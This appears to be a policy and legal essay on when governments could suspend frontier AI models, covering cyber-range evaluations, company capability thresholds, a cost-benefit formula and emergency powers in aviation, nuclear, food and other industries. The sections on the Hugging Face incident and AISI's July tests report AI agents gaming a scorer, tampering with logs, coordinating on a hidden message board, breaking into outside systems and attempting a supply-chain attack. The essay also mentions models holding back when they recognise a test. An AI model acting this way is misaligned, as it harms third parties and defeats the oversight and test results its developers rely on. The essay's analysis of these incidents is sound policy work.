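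A developer would immediately point out a flaw in this result. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended, although they had no login credentials. The models therefore started as if someone had already broken through the outer defences. The runs are good evidence of what the models can do from inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they could have got in. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

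AISI nevertheless calls the results a floor, reasoning that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human steering it could improve performance. The setup error made the task easier, but the limits on budget and tools made the models weaker, so the results could still be a floor. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### From a test to an attack

The largest difference between these tests and a real attack is that the tests have no defenders. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team watching for intruders, and some Windows protections were off for technical reasons. In The Last Ones, a model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. If an attacker needs 15 hours inside a well-monitored company, its staff have that long to notice. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*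 reports the National Cyber Security Centre's view that the results do not show a model could evade a capable security team.

Many companies have no such team. The centre notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Those networks are the more relevant comparison for an emergency order, because an attacker can pick the weakest victims.

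AISI also ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. A customer of the hosted model would have to get past those safeguards and the developer's monitoring, but someone with stolen weights would not. An open-weight model of similar ability would remove both obstacles for everyone. AISI found that recent open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. If Haigh is right, an order against a hosted model would keep the capability from attackers for only months, though that could give companies time to repair their systems.

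In a range, the evaluators also choose the target network, state the objective and, in The Last Ones, grant the first access. A real attacker has to find a suitable victim and work out what is worth taking. Real networks include cloud services, old equipment and users who make mistakes, none of which Zero Energy has. These can make an attack harder or easier, so a court should not assume that every unrealistic feature of a range makes the model look more capable than it is.

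The cost of an attack determines how many people could mount one and how often. Dividing the $168 cost of an attempt by a success rate of 74%, the lowest in the interval, gives an average of about $230 per successful takeover of Zero Energy. A human expert would charge far more for two days' work. The $230 excludes the cost of getting access to the model without safeguards, which may be most of the difficulty if the model is closed.

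A model that can find security flaws helps whoever finds them first, including defenders, who can then fix them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer cyber restrictions, after many had complained of refusals. An order that withdraws a model from everyone also takes it away from defenders. Attackers may still gain more from a given model, because they need only one open route and many organisations take weeks to install fixes. Haigh advises installing them within hours.

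### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026. The intrusion had many features that the ranges lack, including a real company with a working security team. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal-only research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

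The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. In a summary of events between 7 and 13 July, Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a hidden message board.

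In July, an early account in Fortune (2026) said that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a fuller investigation, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Neither account suggests that anyone had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The motive matters to an agency that has to prove loss of control, but it doesn't change the evidence of capability.

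The incident shows that by July, AI agents could sustain an operation for several days against a target that no evaluator had prepared. But about 1,200 agents worked at once on a leading developer's computers, resources that few criminals could match, and Hugging Face detected and stopped them. The success rate is also unknown, because nobody has published how many similar test runs ended without an intrusion.

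OpenAI had warning of the problem. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the behaviour behind the intrusion had emerged in the company's research environment in May, and that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment (training a model to do what its developer intends) as much as of security. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI had guardrails that could detect the activity but was not relying on them where its models had the fewest restrictions.

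Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report notes. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, while the web version of their report gives a start date of 26 June. On either account, their review did not cover the first signs in May, which would matter most to a plaintiff trying to show that OpenAI should have acted earlier.

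### When the test causes the harm

AISI, a government evaluator, had a similar problem in tests it ran from 25 to 28 July. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the institute's technical paper on the tests. Across 122 test attempts, the institute found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of them against real people and organisations. In the most serious, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim through software the victim trusts. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

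OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19, explains that AISI had turned on internet access so the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. It is unclear how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people. That uncertainty makes the episode harder to use as proof of deliberate misconduct, but it does not reduce the danger to the people affected.

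AISI then studied the behaviour in simulation. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. This comparison does not measure how often such attacks would succeed against real targets.

A dangerous-capability evaluation can therefore injure third parties, so an agency that orders one should specify how the evaluator will contain the model, who will watch the runs and who can stop them. AISI changed its security after the July incident and ran Zero Energy with the internet off. Turning off the internet protects outsiders but also removes the online tools and information that a real attacker would have, so a safer test may understate what the model can do.

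## Deciding when a finding justifies emergency action

Someone has to decide, preferably in advance, which findings are serious enough to act on, because a high test score is not in itself a reason to stop a model. A trigger is the finding or event that a law or policy requires before a stated action may or must be taken. For an emergency order, the trigger can be a capability that testers find, a demonstrated failure of safeguards, or harm that has happened or nearly happened. Acting on an early trigger can prevent more harm, but it is also more likely to stop a model that would have caused no harm.

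### Capability, failed safeguards and harm

Testers can find a dangerous capability before a model is released, and sometimes before its training has finished. For an open-weight model, such a finding is the only trigger for emergency action that comes early enough. The developer holds most of the evidence, including the version of the model without safeguards and the internal test logs, and it controls what government testers can see.

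Capability findings will produce many false alarms. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the others. Out of 100 models, the test flags nine dangerous ones and nine harmless ones, so half of its alarms are false. Nobody appears to have measured these rates for a real test. Tests can also miss a capability, for example if the model recognises the test and holds back. Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, writes that Google's newest model is much more aware of being tested, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results.

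A policy can allow action even earlier if it is triggered when the developer cannot rule out the capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out its Critical level for Astra. It confirmed the finding 25 days later. But a poor test rules out very little, so this trigger can penalise a developer for weak testing as much as for a dangerous model.

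Safeguard failures usually emerge after release, when outsiders can attack the public version. The person who finds a bypass has the first evidence, and anyone with an account can try to reproduce it, so the developer has less control over this evidence than over evidence of a dangerous capability. How often a safeguard failure would wrongly trigger emergency action depends on how serious the bypass must be. The UK AI Security Institute has found a jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a rule that any jailbreak justifies suspension would cover every model on the market. Maldonado proposes a standard rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the public catalogue of software flaws, to give "severe risk" a consistent technical meaning.

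The June dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows what happens without such a standard. According to Maldonado, the government presented its evidence orally and the public accounts conflict. White House adviser David Sacks reportedly said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, while Anthropic said that nobody had told it about a jailbreak that produced a harmful result. A written report to the company and a dated reply would at least have shown what Anthropic was told and how it responded.

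Actual harm is the last evidence to arrive and the hardest to dispute. Mistakes are mostly about which model was involved and whether the attacker could have succeeded without it. The victim knows what happened, but often only the developer can tell which model was involved, as Hugging Face found in July. For biological weapons, waiting for harm is close to useless because the first incident could be the catastrophe. A failed attack is a better trigger for emergency action because it provides real-world evidence while there is still time to act.

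These triggers are stronger in combination. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face incident and the early test evidence on Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards during training. An agency could reasonably demand information or outside testing on a capability finding alone, and reserve suspension for cases that also involve a serious unrepaired bypass or a real incident. It would need to act more readily on the capability finding for an open-weight model, because the weights can't be recalled once they are released.

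### The thresholds developers set for themselves

The large developers have published policies that tie capability levels to safeguards. Anthropic describes its original policy, from September 2023, as a set of if-then commitments: if a model exceeded a certain capability level, the company should introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out attacks at scale. OpenAI first treated a released model as High in this area in February 2026. A model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

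Astra became the first model at the Critical level on 1 September. It had scored 100% on a public test of exploit development, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen the answers in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI based the Critical rating on these results and on Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system. The definition of Critical refers to "many" systems without giving a number, so a lawyer could question whether so few targets qualify.

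OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release but did not abandon the model. After the Hugging Face incident it paused some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It then judged its safeguards sufficient for release and at first limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests Astra did not refuse would still have to get past the company's filters and account monitoring.

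Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, so it treats Mythos 5 as having passed. It therefore applies real-time filters, access controls and security against theft of the model's weights.

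A model reaches the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists, from design to deployment. The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed this threshold came from a harmless exercise in protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six teams each paired a biologist who had a doctorate with a specialist in using AI models. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease expert beat all three teams that had one. In 16 hours the teams produced work that graders thought would otherwise take 40 to 95 working days. The exercise had only six teams and apparently none working without AI, so it is suggestive at most.

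However, Anthropic also found that the model rarely produced new ideas and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. Because of these weaknesses, it judged in June that the model had not crossed the threshold, although it thought the model could probably speed up expert teams and materially raise their chances of success. It also thought a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected model, for instance by stealing the weights. The company still added filters on advanced biology to the public version and planned access for vetted researchers. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

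Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. The critical level for cyberattacks is similar. Google also sets alert thresholds, which should warn staff before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches a critical level, Google writes a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before releasing it. Google requires these misuse safeguards only for external release, although it separately assesses high-risk internal use for the danger of a model acting on its own.

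According to Zvi, Google could not rule out in its safety summary that Gemini 4 Argon had reached various thresholds. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google initially limited the model to trusted cyber defenders, with a wider release planned for later, and gave the US government early access under the voluntary testing scheme. In these cases, no developer's own threshold kept a model off the market permanently.

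### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, replaced that unconditional commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

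Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. It will delay if it has a significant lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not matched them. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research, so a model that crossed CB-2 but not that research threshold would trigger neither. Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, but that creates no obligation a court could enforce.

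### A company threshold as legal evidence

Crossing a company's own threshold is by itself a weak legal basis for emergency action, unless a statute or contract gives the threshold legal force. The company writes the definition, runs the tests, decides whether the result counts and can change the wording. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. A rule based only on these policies would also miss developers that set no threshold and be hardest on the companies that wrote the most demanding definitions.

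Anthropic revised CB-2 on 26 May 2026, about two weeks before it judged Mythos 5 against it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier version focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", whereas the new one requires the model to substitute functionally for world-leading experts. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. A plaintiff would certainly ask whether Mythos 5 had crossed the earlier threshold, which is at least arguable because Anthropic itself believes the model could help expert teams. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the definition to suit the model, but it shows why an agency should save a dated copy of the policy with every company finding it relies on.

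A good reply to these objections is that the developer knows more about the model than anyone else and usually has a commercial reason to understate danger. When OpenAI calls its own model Critical, a judge can therefore treat this as an admission. In US courts, the hearsay rule generally does not exclude a party's own statement when an opponent offers it. However, the admission may harm OpenAI's interests less than it seems to, because a claim of dangerous power can also advertise a product. The statement that calls Astra Critical also defends its safeguards as sufficient, so a plaintiff would have to rely on the first claim while disputing the second.

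Using these admissions against developers could also discourage them from making any. Maldonado warns that companies may be less open about vulnerabilities if the government responds with recalls. OpenAI disclosed its doubts about Astra the day after forming them. If an agency had used that notice as its main proof for a shutdown, other companies' lawyers would have advised them to test less, or at least to write less down. For a similar reason, US evidence law limits the use of later repairs to prove earlier fault.

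The best compromise is probably to treat a company's finding as a reason for immediate independent testing, and to base any emergency order on the results. An agency without time to test could still rely on the finding alone, but it should ask for an order that expires sooner.

### The break-even probability

Suspending a model makes sense, in terms of expected cost, if the harm it prevents is worth more than the suspension costs. Let p be the probability that the harm will occur during the suspension period if nobody acts. H is the size of the harm, r is the share of the risk that the order removes, and C is the cost of suspending. The expected harm prevented is p × H × r, so suspension is worth its cost when

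p > C / (H × r)

All the figures that follow are hypothetical. If suspension costs $500 million, the harm would be $100 billion and the order removes 30% of the risk, the break-even probability is

500 million / (100 billion × 0.3) ≈ 0.017, or about 1.7%

The risk estimate should cover the same period as the suspension. A constant risk of 1.7% a month adds up to about 18% a year, so someone who thinks the annual risk is 2% should not approve a one-month suspension on these figures. C should include losses to users as well as to the developer. Maldonado notes that when Fable 5 went offline, British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers were using it. She also expects buyers to spend money on backup suppliers afterwards.

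A narrower order may be better even when suspension passes the test. Suppose that blocking one dangerous function costs $50 million and removes 20% of the risk. Its break-even probability is 0.25%. Full suspension costs another $450 million and removes only another 10% of the risk, so the extra step is justified only above 4.5%. At 2%, suspension is better than doing nothing, but the narrower order is better still. An agency should therefore compare each remedy with the next milder one.

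### When other models can do the same

The hardest number to defend will often be r, because attackers can switch to another model. One way to estimate r is to multiply the share of total risk that comes through this model by the fraction of that share that would not return through a substitute. In the hypothetical case above, 60% of the risk might come through the model, and half of that 60% would return when attackers switched, so r = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The table holds C and H constant and changes only how much of the risk returns.

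| Share of the model's risk that returns through substitutes | r | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 0.06 | 8.3% |
| 98% | 0.012 | 42% |
| 100% | 0 | No probability is high enough |

With these costs, once r falls below 0.5%, even certain harm would not justify the order. This is why Anthropic's claim that other public models could reproduce the Fable 5 jailbreak mattered so much. If the claim was true, the order removed very little risk. An agency can check such a claim by running the same tasks on the other models, using whatever bypass an attacker would need for each. A model that an attacker can't access is not a substitute, however capable it is.

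A company's threshold does not supply this number. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's CB-2 threshold compares a model with the best AI available in 2023. A model could cross either threshold and still add little to what other models offer today. Both companies consider competitors later, when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the comparison with competitors is a major factor in a decision to proceed, Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small.

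The comparison can prevent any action when three companies sell equally dangerous models, because each can truthfully argue that suspending its model alone would achieve almost nothing. Suppose that suspending all three would remove 60% of the risk and cost $1.5 billion. The break-even probability would then be 2.5%, far lower than for any one of them alone. An agency facing equally dangerous models should consider a joint order before it concludes that none is worth suspending.

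Time also changes r. As open-weight models catch up, a long suspension of a hosted model removes less risk towards its end, although any flaws that software makers repair during it stay repaired. If defenders lose more from the suspension than attackers do, r is negative and the order increases the risk.

### What the formula leaves out

Errors in the formula's inputs carry through to its result. Google describes its own estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios as highly uncertain, because there is little historical data. In the original example, the break-even probability would be about 17% if H were $10 billion and about 0.17% if H were $1 trillion. Officials who disagree about H by a factor of 100 can reach opposite decisions from identical test results, so the file should include ranges and identify who estimated them.

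Comparing expected costs also puts a lost month of business and a pandemic on the same scale. A business can usually recover from a short suspension, but deaths are irreversible, and many people would accept a higher expected cost to avoid them. This favours short orders early on, especially if testers can use the time to reduce their uncertainty. The argument is much weaker for dissolving a company or deleting a model, because those are also irreversible.

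The formula also leaves out fairness. A suspension may burden a developer that did nothing unlawful and customers who had no part in the dispute. Repeated false alarms may also make officials slower to act on a real one, and companies slower to report it. The formula is a guide to policy and confers no legal power. An emergency order can easily pass the break-even test and still fail in court because the agency's statute doesn't cover the model.

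### What the file should contain

Before anyone asks for an emergency order, the file should contain:

- A written statement of the trigger, identifying whether the ground is capability, failed safeguards or harm, with the date and source of each finding.
- The exact model version tested, the tools it had and whether its safeguards were on.
- The full test record, including failed runs, and a second team's attempt to reproduce the main result.
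- For a jailbreak, the steps to reproduce it, what help it releases and how reliably.
- Results for the best alternative models on the same tasks, including open-weight and foreign ones.
- The developer's own findings about the model, with the version of its policy in force at the time.
- The notice sent to the developer and its reply, or the reason why there was no time for one.
- Ranges for p, H, r and C, with the names of the people who estimated them and a calculation that uses the assumptions most favourable to the developer.
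- The milder remedies considered, why each would fail, and whether the developer can technically carry out the proposed order without a wider shutdown.
- A list of hospitals, network defenders and other users who depend on the model, with a plan for them.
- The legal power relied on, with the evidence for each thing the law requires.
- An end date, the conditions for lifting the order earlier and the name of whoever will retest the model.

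## How other industries are stopped in an emergency

US authorities can ground a type of aircraft, shut a nuclear plant or clear a mine before the owner has had a hearing. The laws that allow this were not written with AI models in mind, but legislators who want a shutdown power can copy from them, and an agency drafting an emergency order can borrow their procedures. The laws also show how much an agency needs to have in place before it can act quickly.

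### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an order that takes effect at once if its head finds an emergency "related to safety in air commerce" that calls for an immediate response. The agency used this power against the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board |
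| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board |
| 11 March 2019 | China grounds the aircraft |
| 12 March 2019 | The European regulator grounds it |
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds it |
| 6 August 2020 | The FAA formally proposes a set of mandatory repairs |
| 17 November 2020 | The FAA approves an amended design |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA issues the final repair directive and lifts the order in stages |

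The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 Max three days after the second crash, later than most of its counterparts. MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets* reported that more than 40 countries had already banned the aircraft. Until then, the FAA had kept reaffirming that the aircraft was safe, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). The President announced the reversal himself, according to Reints (2019) in *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*. The FAA had certified the aircraft, so grounding it meant admitting that the certification might have been a mistake. An AI regulator that had cleared a model for release would be in the same position.

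The FAA issued the order on thin evidence. The emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites wreckage that showed how the Ethiopian aircraft was configured just after take-off, and improved satellite data on its flight path. Together these indicated "some similarities" with the Lion Air crash and a possible shared cause, though the FAA did not claim to know what it was. A week later, an FAA notice (2019) to foreign regulators still gave the similarities as the reason for the order.

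Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights. The order also allowed permits for flights without passengers, such as flights to storage, and experimental certificates for testing design changes. An order suspending an AI model needs a similar exception, because a developer can't repair and retest a model that nobody is allowed to run. Airlines that disobeyed could lose their operating certificates, and anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals to review the order.

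The order grounding the 737 MAX had no end date. Perez points out that the FAA's 2013 order grounding the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents had none either, and that neither fleet had to wait for investigators to finish. Each could fly again once its operators had made the approved repairs. For the 737 MAX, that meant new software, new pilot training and a fresh review of the design.

The rescission, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), took effect at different times for different aircraft. Newly certified aircraft with the amended design could fly immediately. The FAA also lifted the order immediately for foreign-registered aircraft, because it could use its treaty powers to keep out any whose home country did not require equivalent repairs. The existing US fleet had to wait until the FAA published the repair directive,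 and operators then had to complete the repairs on each aircraft before its next flight.

The government did not compensate anyone for the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. Airlines sought compensation from Boeing for their losses, and in January 2020 the company estimated the total cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion.

The 737 MAX grounding lasted 616 days (about 20 months), and a suspension that long would be close to permanent for an AI model. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean about a 19-fold increase in 20 months. Boeing could still sell the 737 MAX after the grounding, but few customers would want an AI model so far behind the others. The export order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 lasted 19 days.

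### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and has unusually detailed rules for challenging an emergency order. Normally the recipient can contest an order before it takes effect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders*, the NRC can make an order effective immediately if it finds, and explains in the order, that "the public health, safety, or interest so requires" or that someone broke the rules wilfully.

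The recipient then has 20 days to answer under oath and can demand a full hearing. It can also file a motion asking a presiding officer to set aside the order's immediate effect. The NRC's staff must reply in writing within five days, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) explains that a decision should generally follow within 15 days. The order stays in force until the Commission itself decides otherwise, even if the presiding officer sides with the recipient.

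At this early stage the staff need only "adequate evidence". The NRC's licensing board has defined this as reliable, probative and substantial evidence, even if it does not show that the case is more likely true than not. The recipient must first produce evidence that the order rests on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error. The staff must then persuade the presiding officer that the order is justified.

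This procedure would suit a dispute over an AI model. An agency with one alarming test result could meet the lower standard while other testers spent a few weeks trying to reproduce the result, and would need stronger evidence at the full hearing. The NRC's rules have allowed immediately effective orders since 1962. The NRC also relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act and lets them suspend a licence without prior warning when public health, interest or safety requires it. That provision would not help an agency stop a model that its developer could release without a licence.

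The NRC can shut down a plant before an accident happens. On 31 March 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years while its owner replaced managers and retrained staff. A comparable AI case would be a developer whose safeguards had stopped working but whose model had not yet been used to do harm.

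A later case shows how much a delayed hearing can harm the recipient of an order. In January 2006 the NRC barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, from the nuclear industry for five years, alleging that he had knowingly helped give it false information. He had served more than three and a half years of the ban by August 2009, when the licensing board set it aside for lack of proof that he had known the information was false. A jury had meanwhile convicted him in a parallel criminal case, where the standard for knowledge was broader. The delay was partly Geisen's own choice, because he never used the quick procedure to challenge the ban's immediate effect.

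### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins. The program is the closest parallel to controlling a model's biological misuse capability, because it aims to prevent theft and deliberate misuse as well as accidents.

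A laboratory must register before it can possess a listed pathogen. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, each registration certificate covers one site, named pathogens and specific activities, and lasts at most three years. The laboratory must appoint a responsible official, who undergoes a security check by the Attorney General. In 2019, the Federal Select Agent Program covered 67 pathogens and toxins and had 247 registered organisations. It carried out 189 inspections that year, which lasted an average of 2.4 days (Federal Select Agent Program, 2020).

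The regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, allows officials to suspend a laboratory's registration when it does not meet the programme's requirements or when suspension is "necessary to protect public health and safety". They can also suspend it if a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the owner of certain terrorist crimes. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* reserves suspension of a whole laboratory for an "imminent danger" to safety or security. Officials can instead stop work with one pathogen, by one researcher or in one room. Examples of grounds for a partial stop include missing security barriers and failed air filters, and none of the examples requires anyone to have fallen ill.

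A laboratory whose registration is suspended keeps its pathogens but has to store them securely. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suspension of Registration* (2021), a letter to a laboratory whose name is redacted, took effect the day it was sent. It required the laboratory to stop all work immediately and secure its materials.

Suspension can nevertheless come weeks after an inspection. USDA's *Suspension of Registration* (2021), another letter from the programme, is dated 19 February and cites an inspection that ended on 22 January. The laboratory received the inspection report on 1 February. Officials may have stopped the riskiest work earlier, but an agency that waits four weeks will find it harder to convince a judge that the danger was imminent.

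The programme has also suspended one of the government's own laboratories. Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab* (2019) reports that inspectors found violations at the Army's research institute at Fort Detrick in June 2019, and the CDC halted work there on Ebola and other diseases until the institute corrected them. Officials reported no associated health risks. The institute resumed some work that November and returned to full operation the following spring. A laboratory can appeal against a suspension, but it must stop work first. The Code of Federal Regulations has a parallel rule for plant pathogens.

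### Food and drugs

Food companies must register their facilities with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but they don't need an inspection or the agency's approval first. Since 2011, the FDA's commissioner has been able to suspend a facility's registration when its food has "a reasonable probability of causing serious adverse health consequences or death". The facility can't sell food in the United States while its registration is suspended.

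The company is entitled to an informal hearing within two business days of the suspension order, unless it agrees to a different time. If the suspension stands, the company submits a plan to correct the problem, and the FDA has 14 days to review it. The commissioner can't delegate the decision to suspend, which guards against careless use but could cause delay.

The FDA first used this power in November 2012 against Sunland, a peanut-butter maker in New Mexico, after linking its products to about 40 cases of salmonella. A month later Sunland agreed to a court decree that set conditions for resuming production. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2013.

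Before ordering a food recall, the FDA must give the company a chance to recall the product voluntarily. It issued its first mandatory recall order in 2018, seven years after Congress granted the power. Companies usually cooperate, partly because they know an order could follow. The US government has gotten some cooperation from AI developers even without that threat. According to Perez, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request in June 2026, and the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements.

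The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health", but must then offer the manufacturer an expedited hearing. Secretaries appear to have used this power only once, in 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid. The order allowed doctors up to 90 days to move patients to other treatments. An agency that suspends an AI model might likewise have to give hospitals time to replace it, if the agency could protect everyone else in the meantime.

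### Mines and air pollution

A mine inspector can act faster than any of these agencies, because one person on site decides. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected area except those needed to deal with it. An imminent danger is one that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before anyone can correct it. The order lasts until an inspector finds the danger has gone. The mine's operator can ask an independent commission to review the order, but must obey it in the meantime.

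The Act also requires the operator to pay idled miners their wages for the rest of the shift and for up to four hours of the next one. If the closure resulted from a breach of a safety standard, the operator may owe them up to a week's pay. A similar rule for AI could require a developer at fault to refund customers.

In most other US workplaces, inspectors have much less power. Perez notes that they can only tell the employer and workers about an imminent danger and recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a court to act. European Union law on major industrial hazards goes further and requires authorities to prohibit the use of a site whose safety measures are "seriously deficient".

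For air pollution, Congress combined the two approaches. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can sue to stop a source that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment. If a lawsuit would take too long, the agency can issue its own order, which lasts up to 60 days unless the agency goes to court before it expires.

In May 2021 the EPA used this power to halt the Limetree Bay refinery on St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, which had repeatedly polluted the surrounding area and sprayed homes with oil droplets. The owner announced in June that the refinery would stay shut indefinitely and filed for bankruptcy in July.

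This approach could be a compromise between the AI Kill Switch Act, which relies on an agency, and Anthropic's draft bill, which relies on a judge. The agency could issue a short order the same day, which would lapse unless the agency sued, and a judge would decide on any long suspension.

### Dangerous consumer products

The Consumer Product Safety Commission has a much weaker emergency power. To halt sales immediately, it has to ask a federal court for an order and show that the product presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". The judge can then order temporary measures, including public warnings, recalls and refunds.

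The Commission's case against makers of all-terrain vehicles shows how slow this can be. The Commission began considering regulation in 1985 and voted in December 1986 to seek a lawsuit. The Justice Department filed the case a year later, along with a settlement in which the companies agreed to stop selling three-wheeled models and offer riders training. By then the Commission had linked hundreds of deaths to the vehicles. It has seldom used the power since.

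Much of the delay came before the case reached a judge, because the Commission had to persuade another part of the government to sue. The manufacturers also blamed accidents on how people rode the vehicles. An AI developer could similarly blame malicious users, and an agency without its own power to act would have to answer that argument before it could stop the developer.

### What frontier models lack

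Most of these powers depend on a licence, certificate or registration that the government can suspend. Perez describes how California suspended the permits that the driverless-taxi company Cruise needed to operate, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. No US federal law requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, so an agency has to use a power over something else, such as exports. The food rules show that Congress could create a suspension power without making developers wait for approval before each release. But a registration system couldn't cover everyone who downloads an open-weight model.

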